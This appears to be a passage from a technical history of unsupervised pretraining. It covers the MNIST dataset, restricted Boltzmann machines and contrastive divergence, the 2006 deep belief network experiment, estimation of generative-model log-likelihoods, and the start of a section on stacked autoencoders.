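# Unsupervised Pretraining and the MNIST Digits in Early Deep Learning

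## The MNIST digits and the state of neural networks in 2006

Unsupervised pretraining means first training a neural network on unlabeled data, usually one layer at a time. Fine-tuning then trains the whole network further, usually with labels. From 2006 to about 2012, this was the usual way to train deep neural networks, which have several layers between input and output. Much of the evidence for it came from a single dataset, MNIST, which contains 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The task is to identify the digit in each image, and the usual score is the percentage of test images that a method gets wrong.

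Neural networks were out of fashion when this work began. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers that mentioned support vector machines were more likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled the organisers' remark in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin, and it was the main rival of neural networks throughout the decade.

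### How a layered network learns

A plain neural network consists of layers of units, each of which holds a number. The input layer holds the pixel values of a picture, the output layer has one unit for each of the ten digits, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. In a fully connected network every unit receives the values of all the units in the layer below. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

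h_j = σ(b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The curve σ is S-shaped, hence the name sigmoid unit. It is close to 0 for large negative sums and close to 1 for large positive ones. Without a nonlinear curve like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The network learns its weights and biases, which are called its parameters. A network with 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs has about 636,000 parameters.

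LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give a standard account of the learning itself. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the correct answer. It may be the squared difference between the two, or the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right digit. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss E:

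w ← w − ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice researchers estimate the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time, which is noisier but usually much faster. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives at once. The network first processes an example from input to output. Then, working backwards one layer at a time, the chain rule takes the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs and gives the derivatives for that layer's weights and for the outputs of the layer below. The learning signal therefore reaches the lowest layer only through all the layers above it. Sigmoid units can weaken that signal because σ is nearly flat at both ends, and units stuck there (saturated units) learn slowly.

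The experimenter has to choose the settings that this procedure does not learn, called hyperparameters. These include the number and size of the layers, the learning rate, the number of epochs, and the strength of any weight decay, a penalty on large weights. People mostly find good values by trying several, so a careful experiment needs three separate sets of examples. The network learns its weights from the training set. The experimenter compares hyperparameters on the validation set, which the network does not learn from, and then measures the final score on the test set, ideally once, after making all the choices.

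A low error on the training set doesn't show that a network will do well on new examples, since a large enough network can fit the examples it was trained on. In the 1998 account, the expected gap between test and training error is roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the learning machine, k is a constant and α is a number between 0.5 and 1. The gap shrinks with more data and grows with more capacity. On this view, a large network needed either a large training set or some constraint on its weights.

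### The making of MNIST

The digits come from two sets of handwritten characters released by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the first set, and 500 high-school students wrote the second. NIST intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. The students wrote far less legibly, and systems with error rates under 1% on the employees' digits could have error rates of about 10% on the students'.

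A score under that arrangement reflected both the quality of the learning method and the change of writers. In *The MNIST Database*, the web page where they distributed the digits, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that sensible conclusions require a result that does not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed the collections (the M stands for "modified"). They put the digits of 250 students in the new training set and those of the other 250 in the new test set, then added Census digits to bring each set to 60,000. No writer contributed to both sets. They released only 10,000 of the test digits.

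In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) later reconstructed the whole process by tracing each MNIST digit to its source. They report that the dataset was ready before the summer of 1994, though it was not released until 1998. They also found that high-school students wrote the first 5,001 test digits, although the MNIST page describes the first 5,000 as the clean Census ones. The remaining 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees and are so tidy that they add little to error rates, which means an MNIST score depends mostly on the students' digits.

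NIST's original images were black and white and measured 128 by 128 pixels. MNIST's creators shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box without changing its proportions, and the resampling introduced shades of grey at the edges. They then centred the digit by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each image is therefore a list of 784 whole numbers, from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink.

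This preparation removes much of the variation in size and position before any learning starts, and its details affect scores. On the MNIST page, LeCun and colleagues note that SVMs and some other methods do better when digits are centred by bounding box instead, and they ask people who do this to report it. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. The official test set has the same error, so a network trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on it.

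MNIST has no official validation set. Experimenters who want one have to set aside part of the 60,000 training digits, as Simard and colleagues did when they trained on the first 50,000 and chose their settings on the other 10,000. Keysers (2006), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, listed the lack of a validation set as a disadvantage of the dataset, because people are tempted to try many settings on the test digits and report the best result. He did not accuse any particular group, but thought that one could not always rule this out.

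### Permutation-invariant MNIST

Shuffling the 784 pixels of every training and test picture into the same random order would make the digits unrecognisable to a person. A fully connected network would do just as well as before, because each unit in its first hidden layer has a separate weight for every pixel and the weights start out random, so the shuffle only changes the order of the weights. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a test picture the label of the most similar training picture, would also be unaffected, because it measures similarity by a sum over pixels and the order of a sum does not matter. The same is true of a standard SVM, which compares pictures through similar sums.

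*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006), which set off the interest in pretraining, called this the "permutation-invariant" version of the task. Methods may not use knowledge of geometry, special preprocessing or additions to the training set. Such knowledge helps a great deal, and *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002) argued that anyone who wants the best performance should build it in. Researchers who hoped for general learning methods, suited to sound or text as well as images, left it out because they wanted to know how much a method could learn without it.

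A network's design can build in geometry. A convolutional network applies the same weights to small patches at every position in the image. The best-known early example is LeNet-5, from the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues. Its first layer has six detectors, each with 25 weights for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and one bias. The next layer averages blocks of 2 by 2 values, so that the exact position of a stroke matters less. Further layers repeat the pattern on a coarser scale. Because each detector reuses its weights across the image, LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections but only about 60,000 parameters. If someone shuffled the pixels, the patches would no longer contain pieces of strokes, and the design would lose its advantage.

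The other way is to add distorted copies of the training pictures. A 4 shifted one pixel to the left is still a 4, but shifting it requires knowing which pixels are neighbours. Simard and colleagues went beyond shifts and rotations to elastic distortions, which imitate small wobbles of a writer's hand. They drew a random displacement for every pixel, smoothed these displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, scaled them up, and used them to redraw the digit.

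Hinton and colleagues listed earlier results separately for the two versions of the task. The table below follows their list and adds one result from Simard and colleagues, for a plain network trained with elastic distortions.

| Method | Knowledge of images | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 60,000 examples | none | 3.1 |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers, squared error | none | 2.95 |
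| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | none | 1.53 |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units | none | 1.51 |
| SVM | none | 1.4 |
| LeNet-5 | convolution | 0.95 |
| LeNet-5 | convolution, distorted copies | 0.8 |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | elastic distortions | 0.7 |
| SVM | straightened digits, shifted copies | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network | convolution, elastic distortions | 0.4 |

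Results for the network with 800 hidden units show why scores from the two versions should not be compared. Simard and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.6% with the original training set, 1.1% with simple distortions and 0.7% with elastic ones. Changing only the training images, with the same kind of network, eliminated about 90 errors on the test set. The SVM's lead over the best plain networks was only about ten digits, or 0.1 percentage points, which is about the uncertainty LeCun and colleagues gave for such scores. Comparing a permutation-invariant score of 1.4% with the convolutional network's 0.4% is therefore almost no help in judging the merits of the two learning algorithms.

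Plain backpropagation was not a very firm baseline, because its results had also improved a good deal without any new idea. Its best error rate without built-in knowledge of images fell from 2.95% in 1998 to about 1.5% by 2005, through small initial weights, the cross-entropy loss, gentle learning rates and carefully chosen weight decay. Simard and colleagues saw a similar improvement in their own experiments and suggested that faster computers had helped by letting them train for hundreds of epochs.

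Keysers cites an error rate of about 0.2% for human readers, or about 20 test digits. This is a rough estimate because nobody had measured human error on the whole test set, and it applies to ordinary pictures, not shuffled ones. Keysers also compared the mistakes of four of the best systems and found only eight digits that all four got wrong, but the hard cases included 4s and 9s that no one could tell apart from the image alone.

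### The trouble with depth

Every plain network in the table has one or two hidden layers, but there were theoretical reasons to want more. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (late 2006), Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues give the example of parity, which is whether a string of d ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A common type of SVM needs on the order of 2^d parameters and examples to represent this function. A network with one hidden layer needs about d² parameters, and a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d needs only about d. If recognising objects or speech resembled parity in this respect, shallow methods would need impossible amounts of data. The argument is about what a deep network can represent, and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights.

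In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) wrote that the vast majority of neural network research had kept to a single hidden layer because networks with more than two or three layers were hard to train. Bengio and colleagues wrote elsewhere that deeper networks had generally performed no better than those with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. They added that researchers had seldom published this result because it was negative. The belief was widespread, but there was little published evidence for it, and both works cite the same 1992 paper by Gerald Tesauro in support.

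The common explanation was that gradient descent got stuck. It starts from random weights and moves only downhill, so it can end up in a poor local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, or on a plateau, where the slope almost vanishes. Bengio and LeCun's chapter describes the problem as especially bad for narrow networks and for fully connected ones, whose hidden units are interchangeable. In the 1998 paper, however, LeCun, Bengio and their colleagues had observed that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and called this something of a theoretical mystery. The fully connected networks in their comparison had at most two hidden layers, so the two statements can both be true, but in 2006 the explanation was still a conjecture.

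Convolutional networks were the known exception. LeNet-5 has seven layers, and ordinary backpropagation trained it well. Weight sharing helps explain why such a network does well on new digits, because having fewer parameters reduces the gap between training and test error. It explains less clearly why gradient descent can cope with the depth. In slides dated August 2006, LeCun (2006) stated that backpropagation could train deep architectures "reasonably well", and better if they had some structure, as convolutional networks do. He answered "NO!" to the question of whether the problem of training deep architectures had been solved.

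The permutation-invariant task ruled out convolutional networks. A deep network had to use fully connected layers, the kind most researchers had given up on, and the result to beat was the SVM's 1.4% error rate.

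## The 2006 deep belief network built from restricted Boltzmann machines

In 2006 Hinton and colleagues reported a test error of 1.25% on permutation-invariant MNIST, compared with 1.4% for the SVM. They used a fully connected deep belief network (DBN) with three hidden layers. The DBN is a generative model, meaning it assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label, so it can generate new digits as well as classify images. They built it one layer at a time from a simpler model, the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM).

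### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each connection has the same weight in both directions. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0) and switches at random, with a probability that depends on the units connected to it. Paul Smolensky introduced this arrangement in 1986 as a restricted form of the Boltzmann machine, in which any two units may be connected.

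The weights and biases give every joint state of the units an energy E, and states with low energy are more probable:

E(v, h) = −Σ_i b_i v_i − Σ_j a_j h_j − Σ_ij v_i w_ij h_j

p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

Here w_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and b_i and a_j are their biases. A positive weight lowers the energy of states in which both units are on, which makes those states more likely. Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−E) over all joint states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An RBM with 784 visible and 500 hidden units has 2^1284 joint states, which is too many to compute Z by adding up the terms.

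Much of the work with an RBM does not need Z. Since the units of a layer have no connections with each other, they are independent given the states of the other layer:

p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(a_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij)

p(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(b_i + Σ_j w_ij h_j)

The curve σ is the same as in an ordinary sigmoid network, but its output is now the probability that the unit switches on. The sum over all hidden states also has a short form, which makes the probability of an image easy to compute except for the factor Z:

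p(v) = (1/Z) · e^(Σ_i b_i v_i) · Π_j (1 + e^(a_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij))

This independence is the main attraction of the RBM. In a network whose connections run only downwards, from hidden causes to visible effects, observing an effect makes its independent causes dependent. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a house that jumps, either because a truck has hit it or because there is an earthquake. Both causes are rare, but once the house has jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck much less likely. With hundreds of hidden units, working out which combinations of causes might have produced an image becomes intractable, whereas in an RBM the same inference takes one pass through the weights.

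### Contrastive divergence

Maximum-likelihood learning changes the weights so as to raise the log-probability of the training images. For an RBM the exact gradient is simple to write down:

∂ log p(v) / ∂w_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

The angle brackets denote averages. The data term is how often the two units are on together when the visible units hold training images, and the model term is how often they are on together when the RBM runs freely. Learning strengthens the connection between them if the data term is larger and weakens it if the model term is larger.

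The data term is easy to obtain. The model term requires samples from the model. The standard method, Gibbs sampling, updates all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats until the starting point no longer matters, which can take a very large number of steps. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) pointed out that the samples also come from all over the model's distribution and vary so much that the noise swamps the gradient.

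His solution was to start the sampling at a training image and stop after n full steps, often just one. The visible units then hold a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction takes the place of the sample from the model:

Δw_ij = ε (⟨v_i h_j⟩_0 − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_n)

The idea is that a perfect model would, on average, leave the data unchanged. If the reconstructions drift systematically away from the data, training can correct the drift after a single sampling step, without running the sampling to the end.

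In a small example of the calculation, an RBM has three visible units and two hidden units, with all biases at zero. The first hidden unit has weights 1, 1 and −1 to the three visible units, and the second has weights −1, 0 and 1. The training image is v = (1, 1, 0).

The hidden units receive inputs of 1 + 1 = 2 and −1 + 0 = −1, so they switch on with probabilities σ(2) = 0.881 and σ(−1) = 0.269. If the random draw gives h = (1, 0), the visible units receive inputs of 1, 1 and −1 and switch on with probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.269. If their draw gives the reconstruction (1, 0, 1), the second and third pixels are wrong, and both hidden units now receive an input of 0 and switch on with probability 0.5.

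The update for each weight is the visible value times the hidden probability for the training image, minus the same product for the reconstruction. Using hidden probabilities instead of sampled states reduces the noise. This RBM has only 32 joint states, few enough to compute the exact gradient and the average of the one-step update over all possible draws.

| Weight | Training image | Reconstruction | This update | Average one-step update | Exact gradient |
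|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_11 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +0.381 | +0.381 | +0.472 |
| w_12 | 0.269 | 0.500 | −0.231 | +0.047 | +0.073 |
| w_21 | 0.881 | 0 | +0.881 | +0.343 | +0.405 |
| w_22 | 0.269 | 0 | +0.269 | −0.034 | −0.038 |
| w_31 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.203 | −0.241 |
| w_32 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.213 | −0.286 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, w_21 rises from 1 to 1.088, w_31 falls from −1 to −1.05, and the other weights move in the same way. The probability of the training image rises from 22.1% to 23.8%. Two of the six changes have the wrong sign because of this particular draw. Averaged over many draws, all six have the right sign but are still slightly too small, and averaging over more draws would not correct this.

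The function that the method approximately minimises explains the remaining error. Write P_0 for the distribution of the data, P_n for the distribution after n steps of sampling, and P_∞ for the model's own distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(P_0 ‖ P_∞), whereas contrastive divergence is the difference

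KL(P_0 ‖ P_∞) − KL(P_n ‖ P_∞)

The weight update does not follow the gradient of this function exactly either, because it omits a term for how P_n changes with the weights. Hinton found in simulations that this term was small and seldom opposed the others. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, showed that for almost every data distribution the method settles on different weights from maximum likelihood. This bias was typically very small in their experiments, but they could compute it only for tiny models, such as one with 48 parameters. It was largest for distributions that give almost no probability to large parts of the space of possible data, as real data distributions usually do.

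### Stacking the machines

An RBM has only one hidden layer. To build a deeper model, Hinton and colleagues trained an RBM on the pixels, froze its weights, and computed the activities of its hidden units for every training image. They then trained a second RBM on those activities as if they were pixels, and a third on the hidden activities of the second. The procedure is "greedy" because it sets each layer's weights without regard to later layers. In the finished DBN, only the top two layers keep the two-way connections of an RBM. The model generates an image by running Gibbs sampling in this top RBM and then making a single pass down through the lower layers.

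Hinton, in *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, a set of tutorial slides, explains briefly why another layer should help. The probability that an RBM gives to an image is a sum over hidden patterns:

p(v) = Σ_h p(h) p(v | h)

The first RBM's weights determine both p(v | h), which turns a hidden pattern into pixels, and p(h), the probability of each hidden pattern. The deep belief network keeps p(v | h) but replaces p(h) with a second RBM, which better models the hidden patterns that the training images produce.

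The proof uses a variational bound, a quantity that is never greater than the log-probability and is easier to work with. For any distribution Q(h | v) over hidden patterns,

log p(v) ≥ Σ_h Q(h | v) [log p(h) + log p(v | h)] − Σ_h Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

The two sides are equal when Q is the true posterior, that is, the probability of each hidden pattern given the image under the full model. This holds at the start of the second RBM's training if Q is the hidden probabilities computed by the first RBM and the second RBM starts with the first's weights turned upside down, because the two-layer model then has exactly the same distribution over images as the first RBM. If only the second RBM is trained and everything else is frozen, the only part of the right-hand side that can change is Σ_h Q(h | v) log p(h), which maximum-likelihood training increases. The right-hand side rises from a point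 where it equalled the left, so the log-probability cannot end up lower than it started.

The guarantee applies only to the probability of the training images, not to new digits or classification errors. From the third RBM onwards, only the bound is sure to improve, and the log-probability itself can fall. The guarantee also requires that the second RBM be able to start from the first one's weights. For this, the MNIST network would have needed 784 units in its second hidden layer, but it had 500.

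Contrastive divergence removes what is left of the guarantee. The proof holds only if training raises the average log-probability of the hidden patterns, but contrastive divergence approximately follows the gradient of a different function. Its updates can therefore lower both that log-probability and the bound. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged this, but used contrastive divergence because it was much faster and worked well. They found it reassuring that the guarantee would have held with sufficiently patient learning. The proof was a reason to try stacking, but the evidence that stacking worked on MNIST had to come from the experiment.

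### The MNIST experiment

The network has 784 pixels at the bottom, two hidden layers of 500 units each, and a top layer of 2,000 units. The top RBM connects those 2,000 units to the second layer of 500 and to ten label units, one for each digit. The network has 392,000 + 250,000 + 1,000,000 + 20,000 = 1,662,000 weights, over 60% of them in the top RBM. The two lower layers learned from images alone, but the top layer learned from hidden activities and labels together, so even the greedy stage was not wholly unsupervised.

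Hinton and colleagues began with 44,000 of the training images, divided into 440 batches that each held ten examples of every digit. They set aside another 10,000 for validation, which left 6,000 in neither set. They trained each RBM for 30 epochs, treating grey levels as probabilities between 0 and 1. Training took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor and gave a test error of 2.49%. This was lower than the 2.95% of the 1998 backpropagation network, but well above the 1.5% of the best plain networks of 2005.

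Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Greedy training leaves the lower layers poorly matched to the upper ones, because their weights were set before the upper layers existed. The "up-down" algorithm corrects this, and it does not use backpropagation. It first gives each lower layer two separate sets of weights, recognition weights for passing upwards and generative weights for passing downwards. Each update then has three parts:

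1. In the up-pass, the recognition weights choose states for the hidden units from a training image. The generative weights then change so as to predict each layer better from the layer above it.
2. The top RBM runs a few steps of Gibbs sampling and learns by contrastive divergence, with the correct label among its inputs.
3. In the down-pass, the generative weights produce states for the lower layers from the result of that sampling. The recognition weights then change so as to recover each layer better from the layer below it.

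They ran this algorithm for 300 epochs, with 3 sampling steps per update in the first hundred epochs, 6 in the second and 10 in the third. The validation error fell noticeably each time they increased the number of steps. The network that did best on the validation set had a test error of 1.39%, almost the same as the SVM's.

They then continued to train this network on all 60,000 images. Since the validation digits were now part of the training set, they needed a new stopping rule, and stopped when the training error on the 60,000 images fell to the final level it had reached on the earlier 44,000. This took 59 more epochs. The test error was then 1.25%, or 125 digits, after about a week of computing in total. The SVM had also been trained on all 60,000 digits, so this last step made the comparison fairer, and it accounts for nearly all of the DBN's lead.

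The network classifies a digit by passing the image up to the second hidden layer, turning on each of the ten label units in turn, and choosing the label that gives the most probable combination under the top RBM. All ten probabilities share the same Z, so it cancels out. The published error rates come from this exact calculation, with probabilities in place of random hidden states on the way up. Averaging over 20 random passes gave very similar results. The error rate was about half a percentage point higher with a single random pass, and almost a full point higher when Hinton and colleagues instead found the label by a few steps of sampling in the top RBM. The 2006 paper does not state which digits they used for this comparison.

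### What they tuned, and what they watched

Hinton and colleagues chose the learning rate, the weight decay and the momentum (which carries part of each weight change into the next) by training the network several times and comparing validation errors. They did not try different learning rates or weight decays for different layers. The general design came from earlier experiments on USPS, another set of digits, with images of 16 by 16 pixels, for which the hidden layers needed three-fifths as many units. They did not explain how they chose layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units for MNIST.

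In a footnote, Hinton, Osindero and Teh describe leaving the final network training at a very small learning rate to check that more learning would not have improved the result significantly. They displayed the test error after every epoch. After six weeks it was fluctuating between 1.12% and 1.31%, and it was 1.18% in the epoch with the fewest training errors. Tracking the test error for that long brings the temptation that Keysers warned about, but they kept 1.25% as their result, and the published range gives readers a rare measure of how much such a score varies. The range spans 19 test digits, even though the network was barely learning. The network's lead over the SVM was 15 digits, and whether a gap of that size exceeds chance is a separate statistical question.

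The 2006 paper's abstract states that the DBN classified digits better than the best discriminative methods, which are trained only to tell the classes apart. That claim also depended on which SVM error rate was used for comparison. In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Hinton gave the same 1.25% error rate for the DBN but wrote that SVMs did better, at 1.1% or 1.0%. He cited no source for those figures, and the 2006 paper replaced them with DeCoste and Schölkopf's 1.4%.

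A larger gap is that the evidence does not show how much of the network's success was due to its depth, the greedy pretraining, or the decision to model the images as well as the labels. Hinton and colleagues showed that a deep, fully connected network could match or beat the best known methods on this task. They compared it with other people's SVMs and with backpropagation networks of one or two hidden layers, but did not report how the same three-layer network performed when trained from random weights, or how a DBN with fewer layers performed.

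### Measuring the generative model

Hinton and colleagues also described the network as a "very good generative model" of digits and their labels. As direct evidence, they printed ten samples for each digit, which they generated by keeping that digit's label unit turned on and running the top RBM for 1,000 sampling steps between images. They did not report the probability of real test digits under the model, because that would have required the partition function Z.

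Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, found a way to estimate the probability that a deep belief network gives to an image, and described classification performance as an extremely indirect measure of a generative model. They first made MNIST binary by setting each pixel to 1 with a probability equal to its grey level, which suits the on-off units of an RBM. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to a test image, measured in nats. A model that gave every pixel even odds would score 784 × log 0.5, or about −543. With each additional nat, the model gives a typical test image about 2.7 times the probability.

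Their method, annealed importance sampling, starts from an RBM whose Z is known. With all weights at zero the units are independent, and Z_0 is simply 2^M Π_i (1 + e^(b_i)) for M hidden units. A long series of intermediate models leads from this one to the trained RBM, with the weights growing from zero to full strength. Each run draws an image v_1 from the starting model and moves it along the series, with one step of Gibbs sampling at each intermediate model. Along the way it multiplies together the ratios

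w = [p*_1(v_1) / p*_0(v_1)] × [p*_2(v_2) / p*_1(v_2)] × … × [p*_K(v_K) / p*_(K−1)(v_K)]

where p*_k(v) is the probability under model k before division by its partition function. The average of w over many runs is an estimate of Z/Z_0. A direct jump from the starting model to the trained one would give a hopelessly noisy estimate, but neighbouring models in a long series differ so little that each ratio is well behaved.

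Salakhutdinov and Murray used 14,500 intermediate models and 100 runs, which took about ten minutes for an RBM with 500 hidden units. They checked the method on RBMs with 20 or 25 hidden units, which are small enough to compute Z exactly by summing over all the hidden states. For two RBMs with 25 hidden units, the estimates of log Z were off by 0.2 and 1.1 nats. For a DBN they combined the method with the variational bound, so the DBN scores are lower limits.

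| Model | Training | Average test log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 100 components | – | −142.63 |
| Mixture model, 500 components | – | −137.64 |
| RBM, 500 hidden units | 1 sampling step | −125.53 |
| RBM, 500 hidden units | 3 sampling steps | −105.50 |
| RBM, 500 hidden units | 1 step, rising to 25 | −86.34 |
| DBN, 500 and 2,000 hidden units | 1 sampling step | at least −100.64 |
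| DBN, 500 and 2,000 hidden units | 3 sampling steps | at least −98.29 |
| DBN, 500 and 2,000 hidden units | up to 25 steps | at least −86.22 |

All the RBMs and DBNs clearly beat the mixture models, a simple alternative in which each component has its own fixed probability for every pixel. The RBMs also differed from one another by a surprising amount. Going from one sampling step to three gained 20 nats, and gradually increasing the number to 25 gained another 19. Salakhutdinov and Murray concluded that the common practice of using one step was a poor substitute for maximum likelihood. The small bias that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton had measured in tiny models therefore did not predict the bias in RBMs with hundreds of thousands of weights.

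On this measure, the second layer mostly made up for a badly trained first layer. It added at least 25 nats to the RBM trained with one step and at least 7 to the one trained with three, but almost nothing to the best RBM. Salakhutdinov and Murray also tried starting the second layer with the first layer's weights turned upside down, as the proof requires, but the bound reached only −85.97. They could not confidently say that the extra layer helped. Murray and Salakhutdinov later devised a tighter estimate in *Evaluating probabilities under high-dimensional latent variable models*. It gave −84.55 for the same DBN, just under 2 nats better than the single RBM.

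These scores depend on annealed importance sampling, which usually gives a slightly low estimate of Z. Because Z is the divisor, the scores tend to be too high. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, developed a counterpart that runs the series backwards from a test image and usually errs in the other direction. For one RBM trained with a single sampling step, the standard method gave −106.5 when the series began with a uniform distribution over images, and −124.1 when it began with the average brightness of each pixel. The first figure was about 18 nats too high, and the standard method's own output showed no sign of the error. For better models, the two methods nearly agreed. An RBM trained with 25 steps scored −86.35 by the standard method and −86.39 by the conservative one, and a DBN with layers of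 500 and 2,000 units scored −84.49 and −84.67.

These models all differ from the 2006 network, which had a third hidden layer, label units and up-down fine-tuning, and learned from grey-scale images. They support the view that DBNs were good models of digits by the standards of the time, but they offer little evidence that depth was the reason.

### Why samples and Parzen scores can mislead

The printed samples are weaker evidence of the model's quality than they seem. Salakhutdinov and Murray found that samples from a mixture model looked better than those from the RBM trained with three steps, although the RBM scored more than 30 nats higher on test digits. They attributed this to the mixture model overfitting, because its components had stayed too close to the training images.

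Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that this can happen in both directions. A program that stores the training images and prints one at random produces perfect samples, but gives almost no probability to a new image. Conversely, take an excellent model p and a source of pure noise q, and mix them so that 99% of samples come from the noise:

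log [0.01 p(v) + 0.99 q(v)] ≥ log p(v) − log 100

Log 100 is about 4.6, so the mixture loses at most 4.6 nats. A DBN that scored −84.55 would therefore score at least −89.2 even if 99 of every 100 images it produced were noise, still far ahead of the RBM trained with three steps.

Many researchers also used samples to score a model when they could not estimate Z. The Parzen-window method generates a set of images from the model, commonly 10,000, places a small bell curve around each, and measures the density of the test images under the sum of these curves. Researchers reported the result as an estimate of the model's log-likelihood. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) lists DBNs among the models scored this way, and warns that the result reflects the sampling procedure as well as the model. If Gibbs sampling gets stuck among a few kinds of digit, the score is too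 low. Burda and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a related estimator proposed in that paper, which gave −145 for the RBM that both of their own methods placed at about −86.

Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, an accurate Parzen estimate would need an infeasible number of samples. An inaccurate estimate could still rank models correctly, so they compared published scores on MNIST. These scores are densities for grey-scale images, so they can be positive and are not comparable with the scores for binary digits. A DBN scored 138 nats, and real training digits, treated as a model's samples, scored 243. They then grouped the training digits into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster averages as samples. The averages scored 313, well above the real digits, although a model that can produce only those 10,000 images has a true log-likelihood of minus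 infinity. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites a later comparison in which annealed importance sampling was about a hundred times as accurate as the Parzen method.

Classification is largely independent of all this. Theis and colleagues pointed out that their mixture of a good model and noise would classify images almost as well as the good model alone, because the noise component is a very unlikely explanation for any real image. Hinton's tutorial slides report a variant of the 2006 experiment in which the network first learned from unlabeled digits. It was then given ten output units and trained with gentle backpropagation, and its test error was 1.15%. In this version the generative model only supplies starting weights for an ordinary classifier. Other unsupervised methods, such as autoencoders, could also supply them.

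## Stacked autoencoders, 2006 to 2010

An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode its input and reconstruct it from the code. Within months of the DBN paper, researchers were pretraining deep networks with autoencoders in place of RBMs. This kind of autoencoder assigns no probability to an image, so it has no partition function and no guarantee like the one for stacked RBMs. If it worked as well on MNIST, the benefit of pretraining could not depend on that guarantee.

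### Encoder, decoder and code

The encoder turns an image x into a code h, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction z:

h = σ(Wx + b)

z = σ(W′h + c)

W and W′ are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. With tied weights, the decoder uses the encoder's weights in the opposite direction, as an RBM does. For pixels between 0 and 1, the usual loss is the reconstruction cross-entropy:

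L(x, z) = −Σ_i [x_i log z_i + (1 − x_i) log(1 − z_i)]

For a black pixel (x_i = 1) only the first term counts, and it shrinks as z_i approaches 1. For a grey pixel the loss is lowest when z_i equals x_i. Ordinary backpropagation trains the network with the image itself as the target, so no labels are needed.

Researchers stack autoencoders the same way as RBMs, training each one on the codes from the one below. They then discard the decoders, use the encoders as the hidden layers of a classifier, and fine-tune the classifier on labeled data with backpropagation.

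An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction loss without learning a useful code. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) show in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* that reducing this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information the code contains about the image. But a copy of the image contains all of that information and is no easier to classify than the image itself.

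A code with at least as many units as there are pixels can come very close to such a copy, because the curve σ is almost a straight line near zero, where σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. Suppose each pixel has its own code unit, with a weight of 0.01. A white pixel then gives 0.5 and a black one gives 0.5025. A linear decoder can multiply these values by 400 and subtract 200 to restore 0 and 1. Tied weights make this harder, because the decoder's weights cannot be large while the encoder's are small.

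A bottleneck prevents copying by giving the code fewer units than the input. If the units are linear and the loss is the squared error, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal components analysis (PCA), a standard method that describes each image by its position along the few directions in which the data vary most. Another remedy is sparsity, which allows the code to have many units but only a few to be active for any one image. Denoising autoencoders corrupt the input instead of restricting the code. They are trained to recover the clean image, so copying the corrupted input would not give the correct output.

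### Denoising three pixels

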